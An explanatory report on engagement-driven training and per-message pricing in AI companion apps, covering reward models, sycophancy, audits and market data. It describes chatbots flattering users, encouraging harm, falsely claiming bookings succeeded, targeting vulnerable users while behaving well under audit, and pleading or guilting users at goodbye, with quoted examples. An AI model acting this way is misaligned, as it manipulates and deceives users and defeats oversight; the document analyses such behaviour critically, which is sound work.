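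Chai's measure of success had the opposite bias. A few very long conversations made the average length unstable, so the researchers counted only conversations of 100 messages or fewer. The longest conversations therefore influenced training the most but didn't count toward the published gains in length. Those figures could have missed an increase concentrated among heavy users, like the one in the invented example of the clinging companion.

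An operator could easily correct the weighting by giving every user the same total weight, however much they wrote. But if heavy users provide most of the revenue, a reward model that reflects their tastes may suit the operator.

### Earlier rewards for length and laughter

Researchers rewarded long conversations before Chai did. For *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020), Jaques, Shen and colleagues collected 46,061 exchanges between people and more than 40 small chatbots. They then trained new chatbots on them with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce whatever earns a high reward. One reward was based on the number of turns in the conversation, and another counted signs of laughter in the user's next message, such as "ha" and "lol".

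Their length reward gave the most credit to replies near the end of a long conversation, while Chai's label treats the last replies as failures. Both are guesses, since a transcript does not show which reply made someone stay or leave.

Users in the 2020 study could also vote for or against individual replies, and the replies they voted for did not score higher on the length reward. In one set of tests, people rated the quality of a chatbot trained only on length at an average of 2.2 out of 7, compared with 3.1 for the same chatbot before that training. A chatbot trained on laughter scored 2.0, although training had made it unusually cheerful and supportive.

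The low scores may reflect the methods of the time more than the rewards. All the chatbots trained this way repeated themselves more than the originals, which Jaques and colleagues attribute to the small amount of data. They also found that reinforcement learning could exploit a reward in absurd ways. When the reward counted questions and nothing kept the chatbot close to normal language, it asked one question after another, many of them nonsensical. A modern model can ask for attention in much more natural language.

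### When the reward is approval

An experiment at Meta shows that training a chatbot for approval can conflict with training it for continued use. Users of Meta AI, the company's general assistant, can give a reply a heart, known as a "love" reaction, and do so for about one reply in 1,000. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They used a million replies and set the share of positive examples at 10%.

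The researchers chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. When the share of replies receiving a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of being active that week were 8% higher. People who like an assistant from the start may both give more hearts and return, so this does not show that earning more hearts would improve retention.

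The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. All three had rewards for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The reward for hearts had a weight of 0 in the first version, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third. In a live test with at least a million user messages per version, hearts rose by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and 28% with a weight of 0.3. The gains were greatest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. But helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, respectively.

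The model also said goodbye more often. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% under the larger weight, and the model sometimes said it repeatedly to users who had not asked to leave. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

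An operator that charges per message would lose money on a companion like this. The operator would do better with Chai's continuation label, which has the opposite effect on farewells. A goodbye is usually among the last replies in a conversation, so the label marks it as a failure. Neither signal measures whether the conversation ended at a good time for the user.

Training on approval can also make a model agree too readily. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. This was an early assessment,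 and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the causes.

Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good and the users in a small live test seemed to like the model. OpenAI released it because of those results and began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, which appears in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A companion operator that judged its models only by live tests of use or approval could make the same mistake and have no reason to reverse it, because those tests would look fine.

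### Models that learn which users to work on

Training on feedback can go wrong even when an operator has few vulnerable users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. In each round, the chatbot talked to these users, and the researchers used another model to determine which replies the users would approve of, then trained the chatbot toward those replies.

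In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave good feedback if it encouraged them. Before training, the chatbot almost always behaved safely, but within a few rounds of training it learned to encourage them. In another setting, a chatbot learned to tell users that it had booked their trip when the booking had failed.

The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to give those users harmful advice and everyone else appropriate advice. It distinguished them using background information in the conversation, which described some people as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and others as independent. The exact wording did not matter much, and the chatbot still targeted the vulnerable users when the description did not call them gullible.

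Attempts to prevent this only partly worked. Adding safety examples had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the data often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead began talking users out of making them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no change in the harmful models.

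Williams and colleagues designed the vulnerable users in the experiment to reward bad behavior, and no real people took part. The results therefore show what training can do with such feedback, but not how many companion users would give it. They also suggest that checking average behavior is a poor safeguard, because a companion could behave well with 98% of its users, and with most people sent to audit it, while treating the rest very differently.

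### Engagement training since 2023

Chai has continued to train for retention. Chai Research's *AI Post Training*, a list of its talks and papers, includes work on blending several language models, which reportedly improved retention by 30%, and a talk on training models to optimize retention. Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, told the technology podcast Latent Space that waiting 30 days for a retention test was much too slow and that the company had cut the process to about three hours. A three-hour test can't measure 30-day retention directly, so Chai presumably relies on an early signal that predicts it.

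Chai has also trained the chatbot itself on users' preferences, rather than only choosing among finished replies. A 2025 company press release, WFMJ's *CHAI AI the research lab has now trained a social LLM*, lists several methods for doing this and credits them with more engaging conversations and better retention on day 30. It adds that Chai's users spend 196% more time in its app than ChatGPT's users spend in theirs. That comparison is weak evidence of the training's effect, since people use the two apps for different things.

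*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the company's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's stated goal was to increase engagement, which they measured by breadth (how often people used the characters at all) and depth (how much those who used them did so). After the public launch in July 2024, the team tested eight new versions for a week each, usually giving the new and current models 10% of traffic apiece. Seven of the eight increased both measures, and the largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

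The main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. Meta also trained models to predict what real users would do, including whether they would write again within ten minutes. Nie and colleagues judged these predictions unsafe as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, for example, which favored flattery and farewells. Approval rates also differed between romantic role-play and other uses, so a reward model could score the kind of conversation instead of the reply. Meta used the predictions only to help choose training examples.

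Optimizing too hard for a reward could also backfire. The reward model based on user conversations scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, the highest rate for any version. But depth of engagement fell by 2.9%, and the model had begun to overuse emojis. Meta's team now treats a rate above 65% as a warning. Such failures slow an operator down, but the next three versions brought engagement back up.

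Meta also took steps to balance its data, which Irvine and colleagues do not report doing. No character could supply more than 3% of the conversations, at least 10% of the examples had to come from the start of a conversation, and the team monitored the mix of short and long conversations. The team found that one method of picking difficult examples made romantic and other role-play four times too common, because longer conversations received lower scores. The published list of main constraints includes no limit on how much any one user could contribute.

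Some of Meta's gains probably came from a better product. Unnecessary refusals fell from over 20% to under 5%, and characters became much better at following their creators' instructions. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, which could mean warmth, flattery or both. The engagement measures cannot separate these causes or show whether the people who used the characters more were glad they did.

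*Building and Aligning a Dialogue LLM with User Data and RL* describes using engagement and retention signals to train a chatbot with reinforcement learning. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a model to predict how a particular user will respond to the next item they see, including any comment they might write. The paper's 435,000 examples come from the records of 2.5 million users of a Chinese-language platform that is not a companion app. A companion operator with a good enough simulator could test thousands of replies on simulated users before showing any to real ones.

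### If the label were a payment

All these experiments rewarded use or approval, not payment, and none varied the price. Neither Chai nor Meta charged per message, so operators have reasons to train for engagement under other business models too. Any additional effect of per-message pricing has to be inferred.

In the simplest form of per-message pricing, every message costs the user the same and none is free. A reward model trained on Chai's continuation label with *K* = 1 would then predict whether the user will buy another message, so an operator could train for revenue by copying the 2023 experiment unchanged.

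Free messages would increase heavy users' share of paid messages. Suppose the app in the invented example, with 90 light users and ten heavy ones, gave everyone three free messages a day. A light user who spread 100 messages evenly over the month would pay for about ten, and a heavy user who sent 3,000 would pay for 2,910. Heavy users would send 77% of all messages but 97% of the paid ones. A reward model trained only on paid messages would get almost all its examples from ten people. If the model could also predict from a conversation who was likely to pay, the results of Williams and colleagues suggest that it might learn to treat those people differently.

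Training on payments would also have its own side effects, much as training on hearts led Meta's model to say goodbye. Users who run out of credits may stop in the middle of a conversation they are enjoying, and the companion's last reply would be labeled a failure. When users buy more credits, whatever the companion had just written would be labeled a success. Over many examples, a reward model could learn to favor cliffhangers when the balance is nearly empty, if it had access to the balance or could infer it from the conversation.

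Per-message pricing could also change what it means when a user requests another version of a reply. Chai treated these requests as a sign of failure, and training against them improved retention more than training for continuation did. But if an operator charges for each new version, a disappointing reply can bring in two payments instead of one. Training on immediate revenue would then reward the kind of replies that drove Chai's users away, so an operator that cared about the following month's revenue would have to train for retention as well.

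None of the published studies reports using revenue as a training label or as the outcome of a live test. The nearest disclosure is on Chai Research's *Applied Research* page, where the company writes that it sees metrics "such as monetization and engagement" rise only when it improves its AI. That means Chai tracks revenue alongside changes to its models, but not that it trains on revenue or uses it to choose between models. An operator could choose models by revenue without changing its training labels, by running the same live tests as Chai and keeping whichever version sold more credits.

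## What audits, experiments and interviews find in companion apps

Outsiders can learn a good deal about how companions behave by talking to the finished app or asking its daily users. They can learn much less about why companions behave that way, because they cannot see which labels an operator trains on or which version wins its live tests.

### How companions answer a goodbye

A goodbye is a useful moment to study because the user has just said that they want to stop. De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversation records, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell. The share rose with the number of messages and passed half in the longest conversations.

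The researchers then tested six popular apps, with 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, and then the researchers sent a prepared farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read the companion's reply and judged whether it was manipulative. No actual user was trying to leave in any of the 1,200 conversations, although the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells".

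The paper's headline figure of 37% covers five of the six apps, which gave 374 manipulative replies in 1,000 conversations. It excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, which served as a contrast and gave none. De Freitas and colleagues sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
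| Implying that leaving hurts the companion | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressing the user for an answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% |
| Restraining the user, usually in role-play | "No, you're not going" | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion carries on with the conversation | 3% |

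The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Some of this variation may come from the characters. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random from those on the screen, and users of such apps write many of the characters. A character written as possessive may object to goodbyes even if the operator never trained its model to discourage users from leaving. Replika is a clearer case because it offers a single companion under the operator's control.

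The audit shows that companions can give clingy replies after only four exchanges, but not whether these replies come from training, the operator's instructions or the character's description. None of these studies reports a response from the operators, and De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the designers know how common such replies are.

### What a clinging reply earns and costs

To find out whether these replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. Each person then said goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

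People who got the neutral farewell sent another 0.23 messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. People who heard that Jessie had one more thing to say sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The paper's claim that manipulation raises engagement "by up to 14×" comes from this comparison. The multiple is large because almost nobody kept talking after a neutral farewell, and the difference is about 3.4 messages. At the 2 cents a message in the invented example, an operator would earn about 7 cents from those messages. If the hook worked every night, the operator would earn about $2 a month from it, as much as a light user's whole bill in that example.

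Participants also rated how they felt when they read the reply. Curiosity helped explain why the hint of something more kept people talking. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words under all five tactics, but not the extra time, which suggests that people sent a quick retort and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the increase. The evidence about feelings is weaker than the evidence about messages because the researchers randomized only the replies.

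The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving. People often softened the goodbye out of politeness, and some told Jessie to take care. These messages would look like engagement in an operator's logs. Under Chai's continuation label, a manipulative reply would count as a success if the user wrote back twice, even if both messages said goodbye.

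In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint of something more worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. An operator wouldn't need to wait for a user to become attached before using it.

In the last experiment, De Freitas and colleagues measured possible harm to the operator. They showed 1,137 people a goodbye and a reply from a fictional app. Participants rated, on 100-point scales, how much they would want to stop using the app and how likely they would be to speak badly of it. The table shows these ratings beside the messages from the earlier experiment with Jessie.

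| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterward | Wish to stop using the app | Bad word of mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 46 | 35 |
| Hint of something missed | 3.60 | 43 | 36 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 74 | 67 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 60 | 52 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 48 | 39 |
| Hurt companion | 0.93 | 70 | 62 |

Hints kept people chatting longest and had no measurable effect on their wish to leave the app, while hurt replies gained less than one message and put people off. An operator that tested its goodbyes for both messages and retention would presumably keep the hints and drop the hurt replies. Yet hurt replies were more common than hints in the audit, which counts against the idea that operators had carefully tuned these replies for profit. The clinging may instead be a side effect of romantic fiction in the training data, users' characters or cruder training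 for engagement.

The ratings may not apply to long-term users, because the participants read only one line from an imaginary app. Someone who has talked to the same companion for a year might find its plea touching.

### Rewards and prices around the conversation

Operators can also encourage use without changing what the companion writes. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) followed a fixed script through five widely used apps in November 2025. A researcher signed up for each app, tried its features, bought some in-app currency and a subscription, and went through the steps to cancel. Two researchers independently marked dark patterns in recordings of each app, using a definition that does not require the designer to have intended harm.

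| App | Poor or misleading information | Skewed choices | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 63 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 53 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 51 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 50 |
| All five | 87 | 100 | 89 | 276 |

Many of the skewed choices paired a large "subscribe" button with a tiny "X". In the first group, some apps claimed their characters had "infinite" memory. Paradot told users that the character was forming memories, then asked for an upgrade when they tried to view those memories. HiWaifu played an unskippable full-screen video ad every time a chat opened.

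The totals are a poor guide to which app is worst. A faint "X" and an unskippable ad each count as one dark pattern, and an app with more screens has more places for them to appear. The researchers also disagreed about 23 of the 276 cases, often over whether something was ordinary marketing or manipulation.

All five apps had an in-app currency, which Rauh and colleagues note can leave users with a small balance that tempts them back. Linky, Paradot and Replika gave users currency for opening the app each day, and Linky put this reward on the subscription page, so users saw the offer again when they collected it. The same three apps assigned levels to the user's relationship with a character, and reaching a new level unlocked features, including greater "intimacy". Linky also had slot-machine games and let users spend currency on randomly drawn cards of varying rarity, a form of gacha.

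None of this requires training the model, since an operator can add or remove a daily reward by changing only the app. But some of the design made use of the user's relationship with the companion. Replika showed the user's companion in the background of its subscription pages, and the companion expressed pleasure when the user bought things for it. Rauh and colleagues also counted 171 cases in which an app presented its character as human, for example by giving it feelings or a physical life. They traced 84 of these to text or images from the model and 67 to the interface, and could not separate the two in the rest.

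The walk-through covers only a new user's experience. It would miss a companion that changes after three months or treats big spenders differently.

### What long-term users describe

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults from seven countries who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, for periods ranging from about a month to two years. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats, so the researchers could read the companions' exact words instead of relying on memory.

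Participants described companions that kept conversations going with one question after another. A woman who had used Replika said hers "always followed up" with another question. When a man told his companion on Grok, xAI's general assistant, that she had cheered him up, she asked him to describe the feeling and offered to sweet-talk him for a while. Another woman's companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved him and wouldn't accept her answer when she said yes.

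A 23-year-old woman used BIMOBIMO, an app that gave her a certain number of free messages a day. When she and her AI boyfriend argued, he would block her, and she had to work to win him back. During an argument, she said, "you'll use up your limits really fast", and then she had to pay for more. This is the closest any of these studies comes to the worry about per-message pricing, but it is one person's account, and arguments take many messages anyway. Showing that the pricing mattered would require evidence that the boyfriend started more arguments when her free messages were running out, or fewer with users who had unlimited chat.

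The most alarming case came from Character.AI, where a companion threatened to kill himself if the user left. Another user had created the character, basing him on someone in a book with a mental illness. As in the farewell audit, the behavior could have come from the character's description rather than from training for engagement, but the operator still let the threat through.

Chen and Hiniker argue that such designs exploit people's impulse to look after relationships. But some participants valued the same qualities. An autistic man said that his companion understood his trouble with his family in a way that helped his mental health, and that it was worth the $40 he paid. Wishing someone a good day and asking to hear about it that evening may be a way to draw them back to the app, but many good partners also do this.

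A sample of sixteen volunteers cannot show how common any of this is. The researchers recruited them through Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and contacted some directly because of their posts about their relationships. Participants also chose which excerpts to share.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) offers similar evidence from a larger but less detailed source, 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. Some posts described characters that acted upset when the user said they would be away. One user kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable. That user's attachment produced subscription revenue, which would have been the same whether they sent ten messages a month or 10,000.

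### Do relationship-seeking chatbots cause dependence?

Interviews cannot show whether clingy companions make people attached or whether people prone to attachment choose clingy companions, but a randomized trial can. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made an open model from Meta warmer or colder by degrees. They did this by adding a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity as it wrote. At a strength of +1, the model joked, claimed to have feelings and life experiences, and tried to build a relationship. At −1, it was formal and distant.

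The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of a model, ranging from relationship-avoiding to relationship-seeking. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to four points.

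Attachment did not fade in the same way. Over the month, people using a relationship-seeking model reported being an average of six points sadder when conversations ended, and this gap grew slightly from week to week. At the end of the month, they were also about six points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting it, because people sometimes want a thing more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues found this pattern in 23% of all participants. They estimate that giving 23 people a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one produces one additional case. When people also talked about personal matters, as companion users do, the number fell to 11. Both estimates use a deliberately cold chatbot as the comparison, so they don't measure how much harm a companion does compared with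 no chatbot.

Engagement and attachment peaked at a warmth strength of +0.5, and the warmest model put some people off. The typical model released in 2025 was equivalent to about +0.3, close to the peak. An operator that wanted users to become as attached as possible would therefore not end up with the warmest model. If it relied on twelve-hour tests like Chai's, it would measure how much people like a warm companion at first but miss the later decline.

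The trial does not establish compulsive use, because the researchers set the schedule and so could not observe anyone trying to cut back and failing. Over the month, relationship-seeking models also neither detectably helped nor harmed users' emotional health or social life.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the 28-day trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that Shi and colleagues also drew on. Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. These links remained after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, and some may have talked more because their month was going badly. The trial also had no group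 without a chatbot.

The researchers did randomize whether people used text, a neutral voice or a voice designed to be emotionally engaging. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, about 40% longer than the 4.4 minutes for text users. Yet they scored lower on dependence and problematic use than text users who spent the same amount of time. That comparison is imperfect because the voice changed how long people talked, and the advantage shrank among heavier users. Still, the result suggests that a more engaging product is not necessarily more addictive, which fits the distinction that Allcott and colleagues draw for social media.

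Neither trial tested heavy companion use. Participants in Fang and colleagues' trial talked for about five minutes a day on average, a small fraction of the average for Character.AI's users.

### Does the behavior follow the pricing?

The two audits record enough about prices for a rough comparison of ways of charging, though none of these studies set out to make one. The first column of results below comes from De Freitas and colleagues, and the second from Rauh and colleagues, who told each companion that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app.

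| App | How it charged at the time | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Reply to "I'll unsubscribe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Ads and paid extras | 59% | Not tested |
| Talkie | Ads and paid extras | 57% | Not tested |
| Replika | Subscription and in-app currency | 31% | Asked why |
| Character.AI | Subscription | 26.5% | Not tested |
| Chai | Ads and paid extras | 13.5% | Not tested |
| Flourish | No ads or paid extras | 0% | Not tested |
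| Nomi | Subscription and in-app currency | Not tested | Pleaded |
| Linky | Subscription, in-app currency and card draws | Not tested | Asked why |
| HiWaifu | Subscription, in-app currency and video ads | Not tested | Mild guilt, then walked away |
| Paradot | Subscription and in-app currency | Not tested | A picture without words |

The farewell audit is weak evidence for the theory that advertising rewards longer conversations. The three apps with ads (PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai) gave manipulative replies 43% of the time on average, compared with 29% for Replika and Character.AI. But Chai had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps, so the higher average comes from PolyBuzz and Talkie, and five apps are too few to attribute the difference to advertising.

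Chai's result is also surprising because its history of training for engagement might have led one to expect its companion to cling the most. Perhaps its later work on retention discouraged pleading. The researchers also reached Chai through a programming interface, where the companion may have differed from the one in the app. Whatever the reason, knowing that an operator trains for engagement was not enough to predict how its companion would say goodbye.

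Subscription apps are harder to explain by pricing alone, because an operator that charges a flat fee gains from delaying a cancellation but not from prolonging a conversation. Nomi's reply to a user's threat to unsubscribe, which began "Wait, please don't go!", fits that incentive. Replika's clinging at ordinary goodbyes doesn't fit unless it also makes people less likely to cancel, and the experiments suggest that open neediness makes them more likely to.

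The unsubscribe replies are single messages, so they are weak evidence about any one app. But Nomi's companion pleaded more openly than Linky's, even though Linky had card draws and slot machines and Nomi had no relationship levels or shop. An app that pushes spending in its interface doesn't necessarily have the clingiest companion.

Evidence from general assistants further weakens the link with pricing. Participants in Chen and Hiniker's study described the same coaxing from ChatGPT and Grok, which do not charge ordinary users for each message. Something other than a price per message must be producing much of this behavior. Two candidates are training on users' approval and imitation of how people write to each other. Flourish shows that a companion can let users leave, but it has both a wellness purpose and no paid extras, so the audit cannot show which mattered.

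The comparison also lacks the most important case, because neither audit identifies an app that charged for every message. Rauh and colleagues came closest, finding a default setting that selected a paid chat model when free ones were available. The only clear example of paying for more messages is BIMOBIMO, and the evidence for it is one woman's arguments with her boyfriend. A better audit would send the same goodbyes to the same character from accounts with unlimited chat, full credit balances and nearly empty balances.

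## The market record of apps that charge by the message

The best-documented operator that charges for conversation is Wrtn Technologies, the South Korean company behind the story apps Crack in Korea, Kyarapu in Japan and OOC in North America. Users choose a character or a story world and type what they want to do, and the model writes what happens next. Company accounts and press reports show what people will pay for these messages, but seldom how the operator chose or trained the model.

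### What Wrtn charges for

Crack's users pay in "crackers". According to Money Today's *Not a game?*, a Korean news report, crackers buy conversations, images and advanced chat modes, and one cracker costs 1 won (about 0.07 US cents) on Crack's website. Korean users can read a price in crackers as a price in won, which makes this currency easier to follow than most. Crackers may cost more inside the app, since Sacra reports that Wrtn steers users to buy on the web to avoid app store commissions. Neither source gives the number of crackers per message.

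Sacra reports that users get a small free allowance and then buy packs of credits, and that premium modes use more credits per message and write longer replies. Users who want better writing therefore also pay for longer replies. Charging extra for length weakens the operator's incentive to split a scene into short turns, though premium users still pay for every exchange as the story continues.

Sacra also reports that Wrtn raised the number of credits per message at least twice, in mid-2025 and mid-2026, but gives no amounts. Sacra takes the increases as a sign of strong demand. They could also reflect higher costs, because Wrtn buys its models from other companies and longer stories take more computing.

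### Revenue, losses and users

Wrtn began charging for character chat in October 2024. Sacra estimates that its revenue was about $0.7 million in November and $1.4 million in December, out of $2.2 million for the year. If these figures are right, Wrtn earned very little before it charged for chat.

Wrtn's own figures are firmer. *WRTN posts 15-fold revenue growth in 1st regulatory filing* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports 2025 sales of 47.1 billion won ($31.8 million), up from 3 billion won in 2024, and an operating loss of 58.8 billion won. *Wrtn posts 47.1 billion won 2025 sales, 58.8 billion won operating loss* (Hwang, 2026) gives the same figures and attributes them to externally audited statements. Wrtn has since told reporters that it expects 2026 sales above 200 billion won, according to *WRTN raises $72 mil. in Series C funding round* (Nam, 2026).

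In 2025, Wrtn spent about 2.25 won for every won of sales. Its accounts cover the whole company, including a free general assistant, so this doesn't mean that it lost money on each paid message. Wrtn cited upfront investment and the cost of attracting users. The published totals don't separate these costs from computing, so nobody outside the company can calculate its margin per message or tell how much, if anything, it gains when a user sends one more.

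Reports of Wrtn's user numbers differ about tenfold because they count different things. *Korean startup Wrtn is on track to pass $100M* (Gordon, 2026) gives over 5 million monthly users across Korea and Japan, which apparently includes the free assistant, although the article doesn't say so. Sacra counts only the story apps, Crack and Kyarapu, and puts them together at fewer than 500,000 monthly users in April 2026. *뤼튼, 애플 심사 강화에 韓·日 'AI 채팅 앱' 성인 등급 상향* (조, 2026), a Korean newspaper report on age ratings, gives about 600,000 for Crack alone in October, using data from the app-tracking service Mobile Index. Nearly half of those users were teenagers.

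Estimates of spending per user depend on which user count is used. Sacra estimates that Crack and Kyarapu earned more than $8 million in April 2026, or over $16 per monthly user. Dividing the same revenue by 5 million users would give $1.60. The higher figure is the relevant one for metered chat, and it roughly equals the web price of 24,000 crackers. Sacra infers from it that a small group of intense fans supplies a disproportionate share of the revenue. That may well be true, but an average can't show it, because the average would be $16 whether everyone paid that amount or one user in ten paid $160 and the rest paid nothing.

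The story apps have become the center of the business. Sacra estimates that OOC, which launched in May 2026, was earning $7.2 million a month by August. In December, the Korean news site Newsway reported rumors that Wrtn would close its general assistant in early 2027, though the company said it had not decided.

### Paying the people who write the characters

Wrtn has limited control over the training of the models it buys, but it can change the instructions it gives them, the stories it promotes and the terms it offers their writers.

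Users create much of Crack's catalog, and some of them earn a living from it. Wrtn's product chief said in November 2026 that dozens of creators were receiving more than 10 million won (about $7,000) a month (최, 2026, *이세영 뤼튼 대표 "크랙, 단순 AI 콘텐츠 유통 넘어 플랫폼 수출"*). The best-paid creator's October income was more than 700 million won at an annual rate. ZDNet Korea reported that creators could cash out their rewards from September 2026, and that Wrtn would pay a higher share for works published only on Crack.

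Sacra reports that under one program for OOC, Wrtn buys a creator's work for an upfront sum plus a share of the credits it generates. The creator therefore earns more from a character people find hard to leave. Per-message pricing can thus influence a companion's behavior through the description its creator writes, without any training.

### The Cracker Baking event

On December 1, 2025, Crack began an event called "Cracker Baking", in which users staked crackers to try to win 2, 10 or 100 times their stake. If they failed, they lost the whole stake. Money Today's *AI Chat Apps Earning as Well as Games* lists the odds that Crack published. Multiplying each chance of winning by its prize gives the expected return.

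| Prize | Chance of winning | Expected return | Average loss per 1,000 crackers staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the stake | 49% | 98% | 20 |
| 10 times the stake | 9% | 90% | 100 |
| 100 times the stake | 0.6% | 60% | 400 |

The hundredfold prize was the most tempting and the worst bet. Someone staking 1,000 crackers at a time on it would need 116 tries to have a better than even chance of winning once. Those tries would use 116,000 crackers, and a win would return 100,000. The twofold bet looked almost fair, but its small disadvantage compounded when users repeated it. A user who staked 1,000 crackers and tried to double them five times in a row had a 2.8% chance of ending with 32,000 and would otherwise end with nothing.

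An operator profits more when a user gambles away a cracker, the app's currency, than when the user spends it on a message, because the lost cracker requires no computing. A user who gambled away crackers meant for a story might also buy more. Wrtn did not need to change its model to create this source of income, so the event is evidence of how an operator might exploit an in-app currency, but not of how it trains a companion.

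Users quickly complained that the event resembled gambling, and Wrtn apologized on December 2. According to Money Today's account of the event's odds, Wrtn first announced a shorter run and protections for minors, then closed the event on December 3. *Not a game?*, also from Money Today, describes a shutdown after 19 hours, which would normally fall on December 2. The reports may refer to different steps, such as stopping the bets and formally ending the event. *Not a game?* adds that the event began with no age restriction and that Wrtn refunded lost paid crackers in crackers, not cash. Wrtn therefore kept the money users had paid for crackers they could now spend again on Crack.

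Wrtn said that an outside law firm had reviewed the event beforehand and that the company had no plans to hold another like it. The quick reversal shows that users' objections can restrain an operator when a design is visible and has published odds. Users would have much more trouble noticing and complaining about a companion that gradually became harder to leave.

In August 2026, South Korea's Game Rating and Administration Committee told Money Today that a service would probably count as a game if users took part with paid currency and chance decided whether they gained or lost it. The committee would then have to consider separately whether the service was a gambling game. It thought an app that only let people talk to an AI was unlikely to count as a game.

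The committee was replying to a newspaper, not ruling on Crack. Wrtn distributes Crack as an entertainment app and has never applied for a game rating for it, and the committee generally looks into an app's category only after a complaint or some other sign of a problem. South Korea requires games that sell chance-based items to display the odds, but this rule doesn't cover companion apps that simply charge for messages. The committee's distinction doesn't address the main concern of critics of per-message pricing, that ordinary conversation might itself encourage people to keep paying.

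### Other apps with a meter

Naver Webtoon, a Korean online comics service, sells conversations with characters from its comics. Its Character Chat opened in June 2024 and gives users a limited number of free messages before they have to pay. By May 2025, 41% of messages were paid, and average spending per user had doubled since the first week, according to The Asia Business Daily's *One Year of Naver Webtoon's 'Character Chat'* (2025). Teenagers made up 47.6% of users. The figures come from the company, whose press release Cho (2025) cites in *Naver Webtoon's AI-Based Character Chat Surpasses 100 Million Messages*.

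The share of paid messages could have risen without any user becoming more attached. If casual users try a few free messages and leave while devoted users stay, the paid share will rise even if the devoted users keep the same habits. Naver linked the rise to a growing number of loyal users. Spending in the first week was also a low starting point, because everyone still had free messages to use and there were only four characters, compared with 12 a year later.

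In Character Chat's first year, about 3.5 million people exchanged just over 100 million messages with its chatbots, or about 29 per person. This average suggests that visits were brief and that people evidently can use a chatbot lightly under per-message pricing. Use could also have been very uneven, because an average of 29 would hide a small group that sent thousands.

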